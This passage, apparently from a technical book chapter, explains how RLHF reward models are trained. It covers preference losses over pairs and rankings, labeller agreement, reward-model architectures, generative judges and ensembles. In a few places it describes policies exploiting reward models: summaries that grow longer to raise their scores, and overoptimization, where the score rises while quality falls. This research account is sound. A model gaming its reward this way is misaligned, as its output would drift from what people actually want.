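The general rule also assumes that the odds between two responses do not depend on what else is in the list, which cannot be checked with only two responses. In the example, the top response is 2.7 times as likely to win as the second, whatever the other two are. Suppose that responses A and B are equally good and each wins half the time. With a near-copy of B added, the rule predicts that each of the three wins a third of the time, but a judge torn between A and B would presumably still pick A about half the time. Near-copies are a realistic concern because all four responses usually come from the same model.

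### Back to pairs, with a confidence scale

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to do more work on each pair. The labellers first read the two summaries without the original post and wrote down what they took them to mean, which revealed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post might miss. They then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confidence that one was better to confidence that the other was.

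The loss used only which summary the labeller preferred, and the researchers used the confidence values for quality control. For each labeller, they estimated the confidence level above which labels would match the researchers' own 80% of the time. They kept only labels above this level in the validation set for choosing between reward models. Filtering the training data in the same way did not help. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but including them still made the reward model more accurate.

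One likely reason for returning to pairs is a difficulty that Ziegler and colleagues had described. All four summaries often had faults, and the labeller had to decide whether, say, a factual error was worse than a missing point. Even honest labellers struggled to do this consistently, and the researchers found it hard to tell them apart from careless ones. Comparing two summaries still involves such trade-offs, but fewer at a time.

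### Rankings of four to nine responses

Ouyang and colleagues moved to rankings to collect comparisons faster. Their labellers graded each response from 1 to 7, then ranked all the responses to a prompt. The researchers encouraged them to mark responses of similar quality as ties. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or "K choose 2", which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The 33,000 prompts could thus yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, compared with about 65,000 for Stiennon and colleagues, though the researchers dropped the ties from their total.

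Ranking responses in InstructGPT saves labellers from rereading the responses, whereas the saving in 2019 came from not rereading the prompt. An InstructGPT prompt could be as short as a request for a story about a wise frog, so reading it only once saves almost nothing. But a labeller who ranks nine responses reads nine, while judging the 36 pairs separately would mean reading 72. Ranking clips would avoid repeated viewing in the same way.

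When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it fit the training examples so closely that it became less accurate on new ones. In a ranking of K responses, each response appears in K − 1 pairs, so a response in a ranking of nine could contribute to eight separate updates. This is much like going through the data eight times, and the reward model already tended to overfit after one pass.

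The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element, so that they contribute to the same update. For one prompt, the loss is

loss = −(1 / (K choose 2)) Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where the sum runs over all pairs in the ranking. The factor in front turns the sum into an average. Without it, as the RLHF Book points out, prompts with more responses would count for more, and a ranking of nine would have six times the weight of a ranking of four. Each batch contained 64 prompts and therefore up to 2,304 pairs.

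This arrangement also saves computation, because the network scores each response once and the loss reuses that score in every pair. By the paper's count, ranking nine responses takes nine forward passes (runs of the network on an input) instead of 36, one per pair. It would take 72 if the network scored both responses separately for each pair.

Ouyang and colleagues report much better validation accuracy and log loss from the change, but they give no figures. The shorter conference version of their paper mentions only the saving in computation. Readers therefore have to take the claim about overfitting on trust, though the explanation is convincing and the practice has lasted. The RLHF Book described it in 2025 as the typical way to handle several responses to one prompt.

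### The probability of a whole ranking

Splitting a ranking into pairs treats the comparisons as separate decisions, even though some of them determine others. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so the third pair adds no information. Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders. They form six pairs, and choosing a winner separately for each pair gives 64 possible outcomes, 40 of which contain a cycle and so match no ranking.

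The Plackett-Luce model gives a probability to the ranking as a whole. It assumes that the judge picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on, with each pick following the softmax:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K) = ∏ₖ e^(r(x, yₖ)) / Σ_(j≥k) e^(r(x, yⱼ))

With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probability that the judge ranks the responses in exactly that order is 0.61 × 0.58 × 0.5, or about 0.18. The first factor, 0.61, is the probability used in the best-of-four loss. With only two responses, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

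The losses also push the scores in different patterns. The table shows the push on each score when all four start equal and the labeller ranks the responses A, B, C, D. The pattern matters more than the overall size, which a designer can adjust through the learning rate.

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| All pairs, averaged | +0.25 | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
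| Plackett-Luce | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

The pairwise loss treats the top and bottom of the list symmetrically, whereas Plackett-Luce pushes the last response, D, down hardest because D was passed over at every pick.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two ways of using a ranking. They assumed that people rank according to Plackett-Luce and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under these assumptions, they proved that both methods converge on the true weights as the number of rankings grows, which gives InstructGPT's shortcut a theoretical justification. When the dataset is large, however, the full likelihood's estimates vary less from sample to sample. In simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, the full likelihood also had a smaller error,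 and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine than for rankings of four.

For small samples, the proven guarantee is weaker for the full likelihood, because its error bound grows with the length of the ranking and the pairwise bound does not. Zhu and colleagues think this difference reflects a loose proof. A bigger limitation is that the theory assumes fixed features, which corresponds to training only the last layer of a network. Ouyang and colleagues trained the whole network and ran into overfitting that the theory does not cover.

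The theory also covers only short lists, because people struggle to compare many things at once. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask for preferences over no more than seven options, while the longest InstructGPT rankings had nine.

### What a judgment can tell and what it does tell

A judgment with n possible answers carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a choice between two items carries at most one bit.

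| Format | Possible answers | Most information | Pairs it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two items | 2 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 bits | 3 |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 bits | 6 |
| Ranking of nine | 362,880 | 18.5 bits | 36 |

A judgment reaches its limit only if all answers are equally likely beforehand and the judge is never wrong. Real judges fall far short of this. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five labellers each, and two of the authors later answered 100 of these themselves. The authors picked the same response 62% of the time on the cheerfulness task and 61% on Reddit summaries, where guessing would give 25%. Labellers agreed with one another 38% and 46% of the time on these tasks. The agreement between an author and a labeller was 44% and 38%. (The paper's running text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labellers, but the table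 in its appendix, which is more detailed and includes margins of error, assigns those figures to pairs of labellers.)

Random guessing would match a labeller's choice on 50% of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a subset in which both summaries came from the same supervised model, and about 73% of the time over the reward model's training data. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If that rate holds for long rankings, two people who rank the same nine responses will disagree on about ten of the 36 pairs. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups 72.4% of the time, about as well as another labeller would have.

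We can roughly compare the formats by how many bits of information each answer carries. This estimate treats one person's choice as the right answer and assumes that the other person matches it with probability p and otherwise picks uniformly at random from the remaining options. With n options, each answer then carries log₂ n + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(n − 1)) bits.

| Comparison | Options | Agreement | Information per answer |
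|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, two authors, Reddit | 4 | 61% | 0.42 bits |
| Ziegler and colleagues, author and labeller, Reddit | 4 | 38% | 0.06 bits |
| Stiennon and colleagues, two researchers, one subset | 2 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| Stiennon and colleagues, researcher and labeller, one subset | 2 | 77% | 0.22 bits |
| Stiennon and colleagues, researcher and labeller, training data | 2 | 73% | 0.16 bits |

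Among the researchers, a choice from four samples carried more than twice as much information as a choice from two. But the 2019 labellers, who tended to reward copied text, conveyed less about the researchers' view when choosing from four samples than the 2020 labellers did when choosing from two. In these two projects, the quality of the labelling mattered more than the number of samples compared. This comparison is approximate because agreement also depends on how similar the samples are. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on two summaries from the same trained policy to about 85% for the best labellers on much easier pairs.

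The same arithmetic supports their decision to collect only one label for most pairs. Taking the most common answer from three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, or from 0.14 to 0.22 bits. Three labels on three different pairs would give about 0.43 bits for the same money. When researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that much of the disagreement was not due to carelessness.

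### Lists after InstructGPT

Later datasets often contain several responses to each prompt, but researchers usually still split them into pairs to train reward models. The *UltraFeedback* dataset (2023), for example, contains responses scored by an AI system. Its reward model learned from pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, with a margin equal to the difference between their scores. The margin was zero for pairs from other datasets in the mix that had only rankings.

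*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of list-based losses. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO replaces the reward with β times the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The losses are otherwise the same, so the results are relevant to reward models too.

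For each prompt, the researchers generated eight responses, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair. Each response's label was its average probability of winning. The researchers then trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the labeled lists of responses using different losses. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a language model judge preferred the policy's response to the target text in the dataset. The last column comes from a separate test with lists of three responses that people had ranked.

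| Loss | Reddit summaries | Dialogue | Lists ranked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 67.1 | 44.8 | 25.5 |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1 | 43.3 | 23.5 |
| Softmax weighted by label | 58.6 | 28.9 | not reported |
| Lambda loss | 68.3 | 47.9 | 27.1 |

Plackett-Luce did no better than the pairs, despite its theoretical advantage. This removes most of the practical reason to switch, though it does not contradict the proof, which assumed that the rankings follow Plackett-Luce. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the model using only the order of the responses. It treats a list with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as one with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and imposes an order even when two responses are practically tied. The weak softmax result is little evidence about how well Ziegler and colleagues' loss works. Liu and colleagues note that the softmax works best when few items carry a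 positive label, which describes a single vote among four responses better than eight graded responses.

The lambda loss, which comes from search ranking, did best. It is the all-pairs loss with a weight on each pair:

weight = |2^(ψᵢ) − 2^(ψⱼ)| × |1/log(1 + τᵢ) − 1/log(1 + τⱼ)|

Here ψ is a response's label and τ is its current position when the model sorts the list by score. The first factor gives more weight to pairs of responses that clearly differ in quality. For the best and worst responses in the two lists above, this factor is about 50 times as large in the first list as in the second. The second factor gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list. Most of the losses worked better with lists of more than two responses, but only the lambda loss kept improving reliably as the lists got longer.

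The gains over plain pairs were only one to three points by the automatic judge. Human raters saw a larger difference on Reddit summaries, where they chose the lambda loss 40% of the time, all pairs 19% and Plackett-Luce 16%, with ties making up the rest. The test on lists ranked by people had 155 validation prompts, so the three losses differed by at most five or six prompts. The evidence for the lambda loss is therefore much stronger when a reward model supplies graded labels than when people rank the samples.

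Plackett-Luce remains common in theoretical work. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses it to model a person who picks the best of K responses, with the same softmax as in 2019. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) uses it to decide which small sets of items people should compare. Because 100 items can form 3.9 million sets of four, its algorithm examines random subsets instead of checking them all.

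*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) also uses ranked lists, in this case of clips, to train reward models for robot manipulation. It puts the summed reward from 2017 into the Plackett-Luce formula. It notes that splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but loses its joint structure. The clips still do not share a starting state, because the method avoids resetting the simulator so that it can eventually work on physical robots. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, ranks the clips instead of a person, so the limits on human patience and memory that favoured short lists no longer apply in the same way.

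## The network that produces the score

People may compare two clips or rank nine responses, but either way their judgments only train the network that computes the scores. In 2017 this network was small and started from random weights. Since 2019 it has usually been a pretrained language model with one new layer.

### Small networks trained from scratch

For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues scored each time step with a network of two 64-unit layers. With 30 numbers as input, it has about 6,200 parameters. A simpler method could have fitted the true rewards in these tasks, which were second-degree polynomials of the inputs, but the researchers wanted a network that would also work for goals such as the backflip.

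The Atari reward model takes the same input as the policy, which is the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Four convolutional layers with 16 filters each process the images. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, so it responds to a shape wherever the shape appears. These layers feed into a layer of 64 units, which feeds into a single output. The network has on the order of 100,000 parameters. Its input does not include the joystick action, and Ibarz and colleagues, who reused the design a year later, found that adding the action did not improve performance.

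Even a network this small can memorise a few thousand comparisons if it is trained on them enough times. Ibarz and colleagues trained the reward model on 50,000 batches of 16 pairs before their main training loop began, so when the data consisted only of the first 500 labelled pairs, each pair was used at least 1,600 times on average.

The main safeguard was L2 regularization, which adds a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ keeps the weights small and makes it harder for the network to fit individual examples. Christiano and colleagues set aside 1/e of the comparisons (about 37%) for validation and adjusted λ during training to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They raised λ when the ratio exceeded 1.5, which indicates memorisation, and lowered it when the ratio fell below 1.1, which suggests that the penalty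 is limiting what the network learns. In the 2018 version, λ started at 0.0001 and changed by 0.1% per step, so it needed about 700 steps to double. The rule suits a dataset that grows during training, since the right penalty for 500 comparisons is probably too strong for 5,000.

On Atari, the researchers added dropout and batch normalization. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them, and batch normalization rescales the values passing between layers. Ibarz and colleagues also added random noise to the pixels and a penalty on large predicted rewards. It is hard to tell how much each measure contributed. Christiano and colleagues ran an ablation without the L2 penalty, but their discussion of the ablations does not cover it.

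Ibarz and colleagues checked how well the finished networks fitted the labels. Each tie adds at least 0.69 nats of loss, so even a perfect model would have some loss, and they compared the networks' loss with this minimum. The loss was fairly close to the minimum in four games, including Montezuma's Revenge, and 50% to 100% above it in Hero, Qbert and Seaquest. In Enduro it was more than four times the minimum, yet the policies trained there played better than the human expert. Enduro awards points continuously according to speed, so the program that replaced the human judge picked a winner even when two clips were nearly identical. The reward model could not distinguish those clips, but it learned that crashes were bad, which was enough to train a policy that drove well.

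### One new layer on a language model

Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model from a copy of GPT-2. The original network turns each token into a vector of 1,280 numbers and uses it to predict the next token. The reward model instead computes a weighted sum of the final vector:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the vector the network produces after reading the prompt and the response, and w is a list of 1,280 weights that start out random. Nearly all of the 774 million parameters start at values the model learned from ordinary text. Training then adjusts the whole network, including the new layer.

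Later systems kept this design but started from different models. Stiennon and colleagues added the randomly initialized layer to a model already trained to write Reddit summaries. The InstructGPT reward model started from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, mostly for historical reasons. Starting from plain GPT-3 or from the model trained on example answers gave similar results, so the choice of starting model seems to have mattered little.

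The language systems also replaced the Atari network's elaborate safeguards with a simple rule of going through the data only once. Ziegler and colleagues turned dropout off. With 5,000 labels and batches of eight, their reward model received about 625 updates. Stiennon and colleagues had a larger dataset but used batches of 64, which gave about 1,000 updates. If the network never sees an example again, memorising it doesn't lower the training loss. A network that starts from random weights could hardly learn to process language in 1,000 updates, but a pretrained one only has to learn which of the features it already detects matter to the labellers.

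Stiennon and colleagues found that, with such a short run, the order of the data and the random starting weights of the new layer noticeably changed the result. They tried at least seven learning rates and three to ten random seeds, then kept the reward model that did best on validation data. The 2017 system had averaged several networks instead of choosing one.

### Why pretraining mattered more for text

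Ibarz and colleagues also tried building their Atari reward model with layers from a network pretrained on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. The resulting model used labels slightly more efficiently in a few games. A method that also learned from unlabelled frames brought little improvement and made training less stable.

A likely explanation is that photographs have little to do with Atari games. Layers trained on them can detect edges and textures, but this is little help in deciding whether a submarine should surface for air. Text pretraining is much closer to the judgments a reward model has to learn. Predicting the next word in novels and reviews requires picking up on mood, and Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained this way learned to classify sentiment from very few labels. In their own style tasks, 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000. The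 Atari experiments used a similar number of labels per game for a network thousands of times smaller. This evidence for pretraining is indirect, because the text systems all started from pretrained weights, so there is no comparison with a network trained from scratch.

The policy and the reward model start from the same language model, and Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to combine them into one network with two outputs, one for writing and one for scoring. They hoped that learning to write would improve the scoring, and that a reward model that improved along with the policy would be harder to exploit. The two tasks could also share much of their computation.

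The attempts failed because the amounts of data were so different. The reward model had at most 60,000 labelled examples, while the policy trained on 2 million episodes. The policy's updates kept changing the shared network, so it had to train on the labels many times to stay good at scoring, and it overfitted. The researchers went back to separate networks, and when new labels arrived during training, they started the next reward model from the original language model with a new, randomly initialized layer rather than from the current policy. Ibarz and colleagues had similar trouble on Atari, where both sharing weights and copying them from the policy to the reward model destabilized training.

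### More data or a larger network

To measure how accuracy depends on scale, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. If these trends continued, gaining five points would take a model seven times as large or 23 times as many comparisons. Labelling the existing comparisons had already taken thousands of hours, so using a larger model was more practical.

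The trends can't continue for long, because the labels are noisy. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single human. On news articles, which it hadn't trained on, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on summaries with known differences, because overall accuracy does not show what a model has learned. Labellers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and the larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model chose the original in 97.2% of cases. Swapping two roles leaves most of the words unchanged, so the model's choices evidently depended at least partly on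 meaning.

The edits also showed that the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A more detailed table in the paper's appendix gives these figures as 66.0% and 76.2%, and shows that the model matched people on edits that made the summary longer (89.2% and 88.6%). Longer summaries usually cover more of the post, and labellers valued coverage, so length is a good guide to quality in most of the training data, but it fails when an editor removes something useless. A policy trained against this reward model can raise its score by writing more, which probably contributed to the longer summaries described earlier.

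The larger model was worse at rejecting repetition. Given a post's title and the same title written twice, it chose the single title only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The larger model did better when the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody was asking for advice. It preferred the original summary 74.5% of the time, while the smaller model preferred the version with the question about two times in three. The smaller model may have learned that good summaries end this way, because about two thirds of the posts in the dataset concerned relationships, often with a request for advice.

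### A small reward model for a large policy

Stiennon and colleagues made the reward model the same size as the policy. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy, including the one with 175 billion parameters, citing compute and stability.

Reinforcement learning of this kind uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value function, which starts as a copy of the reward model. If each had 175 billion parameters, the total would be 700 billion. Shrinking the reward model and the value function to 6 billion each reduces the total to 362 billion.

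Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could also be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value function. The larger model could reach a lower validation loss, but in preliminary experiments the smaller one trained reliably at a wide range of learning rates and produced equally strong policies. The small model already predicted labellers' choices about as well as another labeller could, so the larger one could not realistically have gained the almost nine points predicted by extending the trend from the summarisation experiments.

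### Reward models that write before they judge

The 2019 design is still standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a pretrained language model with a linear layer on its final vector, in sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The main alternative is a generative reward model, which can still write text. It reads the prompt and usually two responses, writes an assessment and ends with a verdict such as "A". *Reward Auditor* (2025) explains that a designer can use the log probability of the verdict token as a numerical score.

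A generative reward model is appealing because it can work through a problem before it decides. It can check each step of a long mathematical solution in writing, while a scalar model has to judge the solution in a single pass. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit by training one model to judge with and without reasoning first. In fast mode it gives its verdict as the first token, in slow mode it reasons first, and in hybrid mode it starts fast and switches to reasoning when it is unsure. The table compares these modes with Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices subtle errors and ignores style, and JudgeBench contains difficult questions with objective answers.

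| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
| Verdict only (fast) | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Reasoning first (slow) | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Hybrid | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |

Reasoning added 6.6 points on average. The slow mode required an extra stage of reinforcement learning, but that stage left the fast mode's accuracy almost unchanged, so the gain seems to come from the written reasoning. The scalar model came within about a point of the slow mode, but it used 20 million annotations instead of 20,000 training examples, so reasoning may partly substitute for labels. The advantage of reasoning also depends on how hard the questions are. Wu and colleagues compared open models on RM-Bench and found that generative models did better on hard cases and scalar models on easy ones.

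Small models have often gained little from reasoning. *Think Twice* (2025) found that reasoning reward models beat scalar ones only above about 14 billion parameters, and that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trailed even the weaker scalar models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports a similar pattern across seven benchmarks. Its 7-billion-parameter generative model averaged 64.8%, compared with 68.7% for the best 8-billion-parameter scalar model. Its 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0%, compared with 71.8% for a 70-billion-parameter scalar model. The models also differed in training data and base model, so size may not be the only cause. The strong result for an 8-billion-parameter model in the table suggests that the threshold falls as base models get better at reasoning.

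*CAMEL* (2026) points out that a generative judge uses more compute with every token it writes, and its reasoning often runs to hundreds of tokens, while a scalar model needs one pass through the network. The hybrid in the table used 22.5% fewer tokens than full reasoning, but most of the saving came from easy questions. On JudgeBench, the saving was only 6.2%.

Pairwise verdicts also require more computation, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gets these rewards from a double-elimination tournament, in which a response drops out after two losses. For eight responses this takes about 15 written judgments, whereas a scalar model would need eight short passes. *RRC* (2026) builds rewards from rankings that include a set of anchor responses. The policies trained on these rewards improved as the researchers added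 anchors or let the reward model do more computation.

The written assessment should make a judgment easier to inspect, but it may not be the real basis for the verdict. With only two possible verdicts, a model can often guess correctly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that 20% to 30% of correct verdicts from leading 2025 models came with flawed critiques, as did 44% of those from one 7-billion-parameter reward model. The usual training method rewards only the verdict, so it reinforces these lucky guesses. Also rewarding critiques that resembled human ones raised the average accuracy of the paper's 7-billion-parameter model from 61.6% to 64.8%. Other AI models then compared a policy trained with this model to one trained with the verdict-only version. They preferred the first policy 52% of the time and the second 39%, with the rest ties. The first policy also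 wrote shorter responses.

But higher benchmark accuracy does not guarantee a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reason first with judges that give only an answer. The reasoning judges did better on static tests, but the answer-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched runs. At their best points, the policies differed by an average of 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more quality by the end of training, an average of 130 points compared with 60. The cause is unresolved, though the paper notes that training had rewarded the judges' final verdicts and not the correctness of each reasoning step. The winning policies also had faults. In one answer-only run, 94% of the best policy's responses began with the same line.

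## Ensembles of reward models

A designer who trains several reward models can keep them all as an ensemble, whereas Stiennon and colleagues kept only the best one. Networks trained for the same task tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. Averaging their scores cancels some of their individual errors, and the spread of the scores gives a rough estimate of how uncertain the average is. The 2017 system used an ensemble for both purposes.

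### Three networks instead of one

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks side by side.

1. For each network, the system draws a random sample from the n comparisons in its database. It draws n times and puts each comparison back after drawing it, so some appear in the sample several times and others not at all.
2. Each network trains on its own sample.
3. The system normalizes each network's rewards separately, so that no network dominates the average just because its numbers are larger.
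4. The policy receives the average of the three normalized rewards.

Statisticians call this kind of resampling the bootstrap. The probability that a given comparison is missing from a network's sample is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 1/e, or 37%, when n is large. The researchers held out the same fraction for validation, so each network's validation set presumably consisted of the comparisons missing from its sample.

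Disagreement within the ensemble also determined which clips people saw. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and each network predicted the probability that a person would prefer the first clip in a pair. The system then kept the pairs with the highest variance, which is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. If the three predictions for one pair are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is (0.16 + 0 + 0.16)/3, or about 0.107. Predictions of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 for another pair have a variance of only about 0.002, so the system would choose the first pair over the second.

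If all three networks give a pair a probability of 0.5, the variance is zero, even though nobody can predict the outcome. The rule is sensible here because when the networks agree that two clips are equally good, one more label is nearly random, whereas disagreement suggests that the existing comparisons have not established which clip is better.

Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation and write that a system would ideally choose each question by the expected value of the information in the answer. Variance doesn't measure how much the answer matters. For example, three networks may predict different rewards for a strange posture that the policy is about to abandon anyway.

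### Mixed results on robots and games

Two of the 2017 ablations concern the ensemble. One kept the three networks but chose pairs at random. The other trained a single network and also chose pairs at random, because choosing them by disagreement requires more than one network. The single-network version therefore differs from the full system in two ways, so only a comparison between the two ablations isolates the effect of averaging across networks. The researchers averaged results over five runs for each robot task and three for each Atari game.

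Christiano and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that choosing pairs by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, say the method improved efficiency in around three quarters of tasks. Christiano and colleagues do not mention the single-network runs when discussing their ablations, and with so few runs per task, small differences could easily be noise.

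A year later, Ibarz and colleagues went back to choosing clips uniformly at random. They report that choosing clips by the ensemble's uncertainty did no better than uniform sampling and slowed down the reward model's updates, but they give no figures. Their policies started by imitating a human player, so a random sample of clips may already have been more varied than in 2017.

### A single reward model for text

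The 2019, 2020 and 2022 papers on language systems each describe a single reward model. They give reasons for related decisions, such as the size of InstructGPT's reward model, but not for leaving out the ensemble. The explanations below are therefore inferences.

The most obvious reason not to use an ensemble is the extra computation. The 2017 networks were so small that two more copies added very little. Three copies of InstructGPT's reward model would have had 18 billion parameters in total, and all three would have had to score every response during reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues had already trained several reward models to choose from, so for them the extra computation would have come mainly from running the models.

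The weak results on Atari were probably also a factor. Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2018 Atari paper and the 2019 paper on text, so they knew that the ensemble had not helped on Atari.

Shared pretraining is a third possible reason, though the evidence for it came later. Gleave and Irving tested the 2017 idea on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project. They estimated that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person over four years of full-time work, so choosing comparisons well could save a great deal of labor. Each member of their ensemble started from the same pretrained model with 417 million parameters, but had its own random final layer and resampled data. The program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random, picked one with a selection rule, and revealed its human label, until it had 4,096 labels.

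They tried three rules for choosing comparisons. The first chose the comparison with the highest variance between ensemble members, as in 2017. The second chose the comparison whose predicted outcome was least certain. The third picked a member at random and chose according to its highest predicted reward. None produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing comparisons at random.

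To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then checked whether an ensemble's error on each pair was larger when its members disagreed more. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, meaning that outcomes given a probability of 70% happened about 70% of the time, so the weakness was in using disagreement to estimate uncertainty.

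They suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Staying close to the pretrained weights lets a reward model learn from few labels, but it may also prevent the members from scoring unfamiliar text differently from one another. The program was also limited to choosing among existing pairs of summaries, and a system that generates new pairs might gain more from choosing well.

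### Three ways to combine the scores

Ensembles returned in 2023 as a defence against overoptimization, in which a policy's reward model score keeps rising while the true quality of its responses falls. Reinforcement learning tends to find responses that the reward model overrates, but when one network overrates a response, another may score it reasonably.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

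- Mean: (1/k) Σ Rᵢ, the average over the k members.
- Worst case: the lowest of the members' scores.
- Variance-penalized: the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where the designer chooses λ.

Suppose three members score response A at 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0, and response B at 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0. The table also includes the median and the mean minus one standard deviation, two rules from a later study by Google researchers.

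| Rule | Response A | Response B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.97 | 0.90 | A |
| Median | 1.90 | 0.90 | A |
| Worst case | −1.00 | 0.80 | B |
| Variance-penalized, λ = 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.90 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.42 | 0.82 | B |

B ranks above A for any λ above about 0.035. The cautious rules prevent a mistake if the third member gives A a low score because it detected a factual error that the others missed, but they reject the better response if that low score is wrong.

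Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three of the 2023 rules from one formula:

r̃ = −β log( (1/k) Σ e^(−Rᵢ/β) )

The formula describes an adversary who can shift weight toward low-scoring members but incurs a penalty, set by β, for doing so. When β is very large, the adversary can shift almost no weight, so the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score. If the possible rewards for a response follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces exactly to the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

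The variance penalty can make a response's score far too low when the ensemble's scores are not close to normally distributed. With β = 0.1, the full formula gives response A −0.89, just above its lowest score. The corresponding variance penalty, with λ = 5, gives −8.7, far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as a default, because an ensemble of three to ten members is too small to estimate the finer shape of the distribution.

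They also suggest using the coefficient of the KL penalty as β, which would leave no λ to tune. This can make the uncertainty penalty very harsh. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in some of their experiments, which implies a λ of 50, but the values they used for λ included 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues point out that a tuned λ may compensate for badly calibrated uncertainty estimates, and they allow for a separate factor to set the degree of caution. Their argument is theoretical, so it does not show which value would train a better policy.

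### How well the defence worked

Coste and colleagues could not afford to have people judge every policy, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgment. They used it to label 46,000 pairs of responses, then trained much smaller reward models, most often with 44 million parameters, on these labels. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data in different orders and with different random initial weights in the final layer. Unlike the 2017 work, they did not resample the data, because training on less data gave worse reward models.

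They tested the ensembles with best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses, here up to 12,500, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. They also used the ensembles to train policies with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models at the time.

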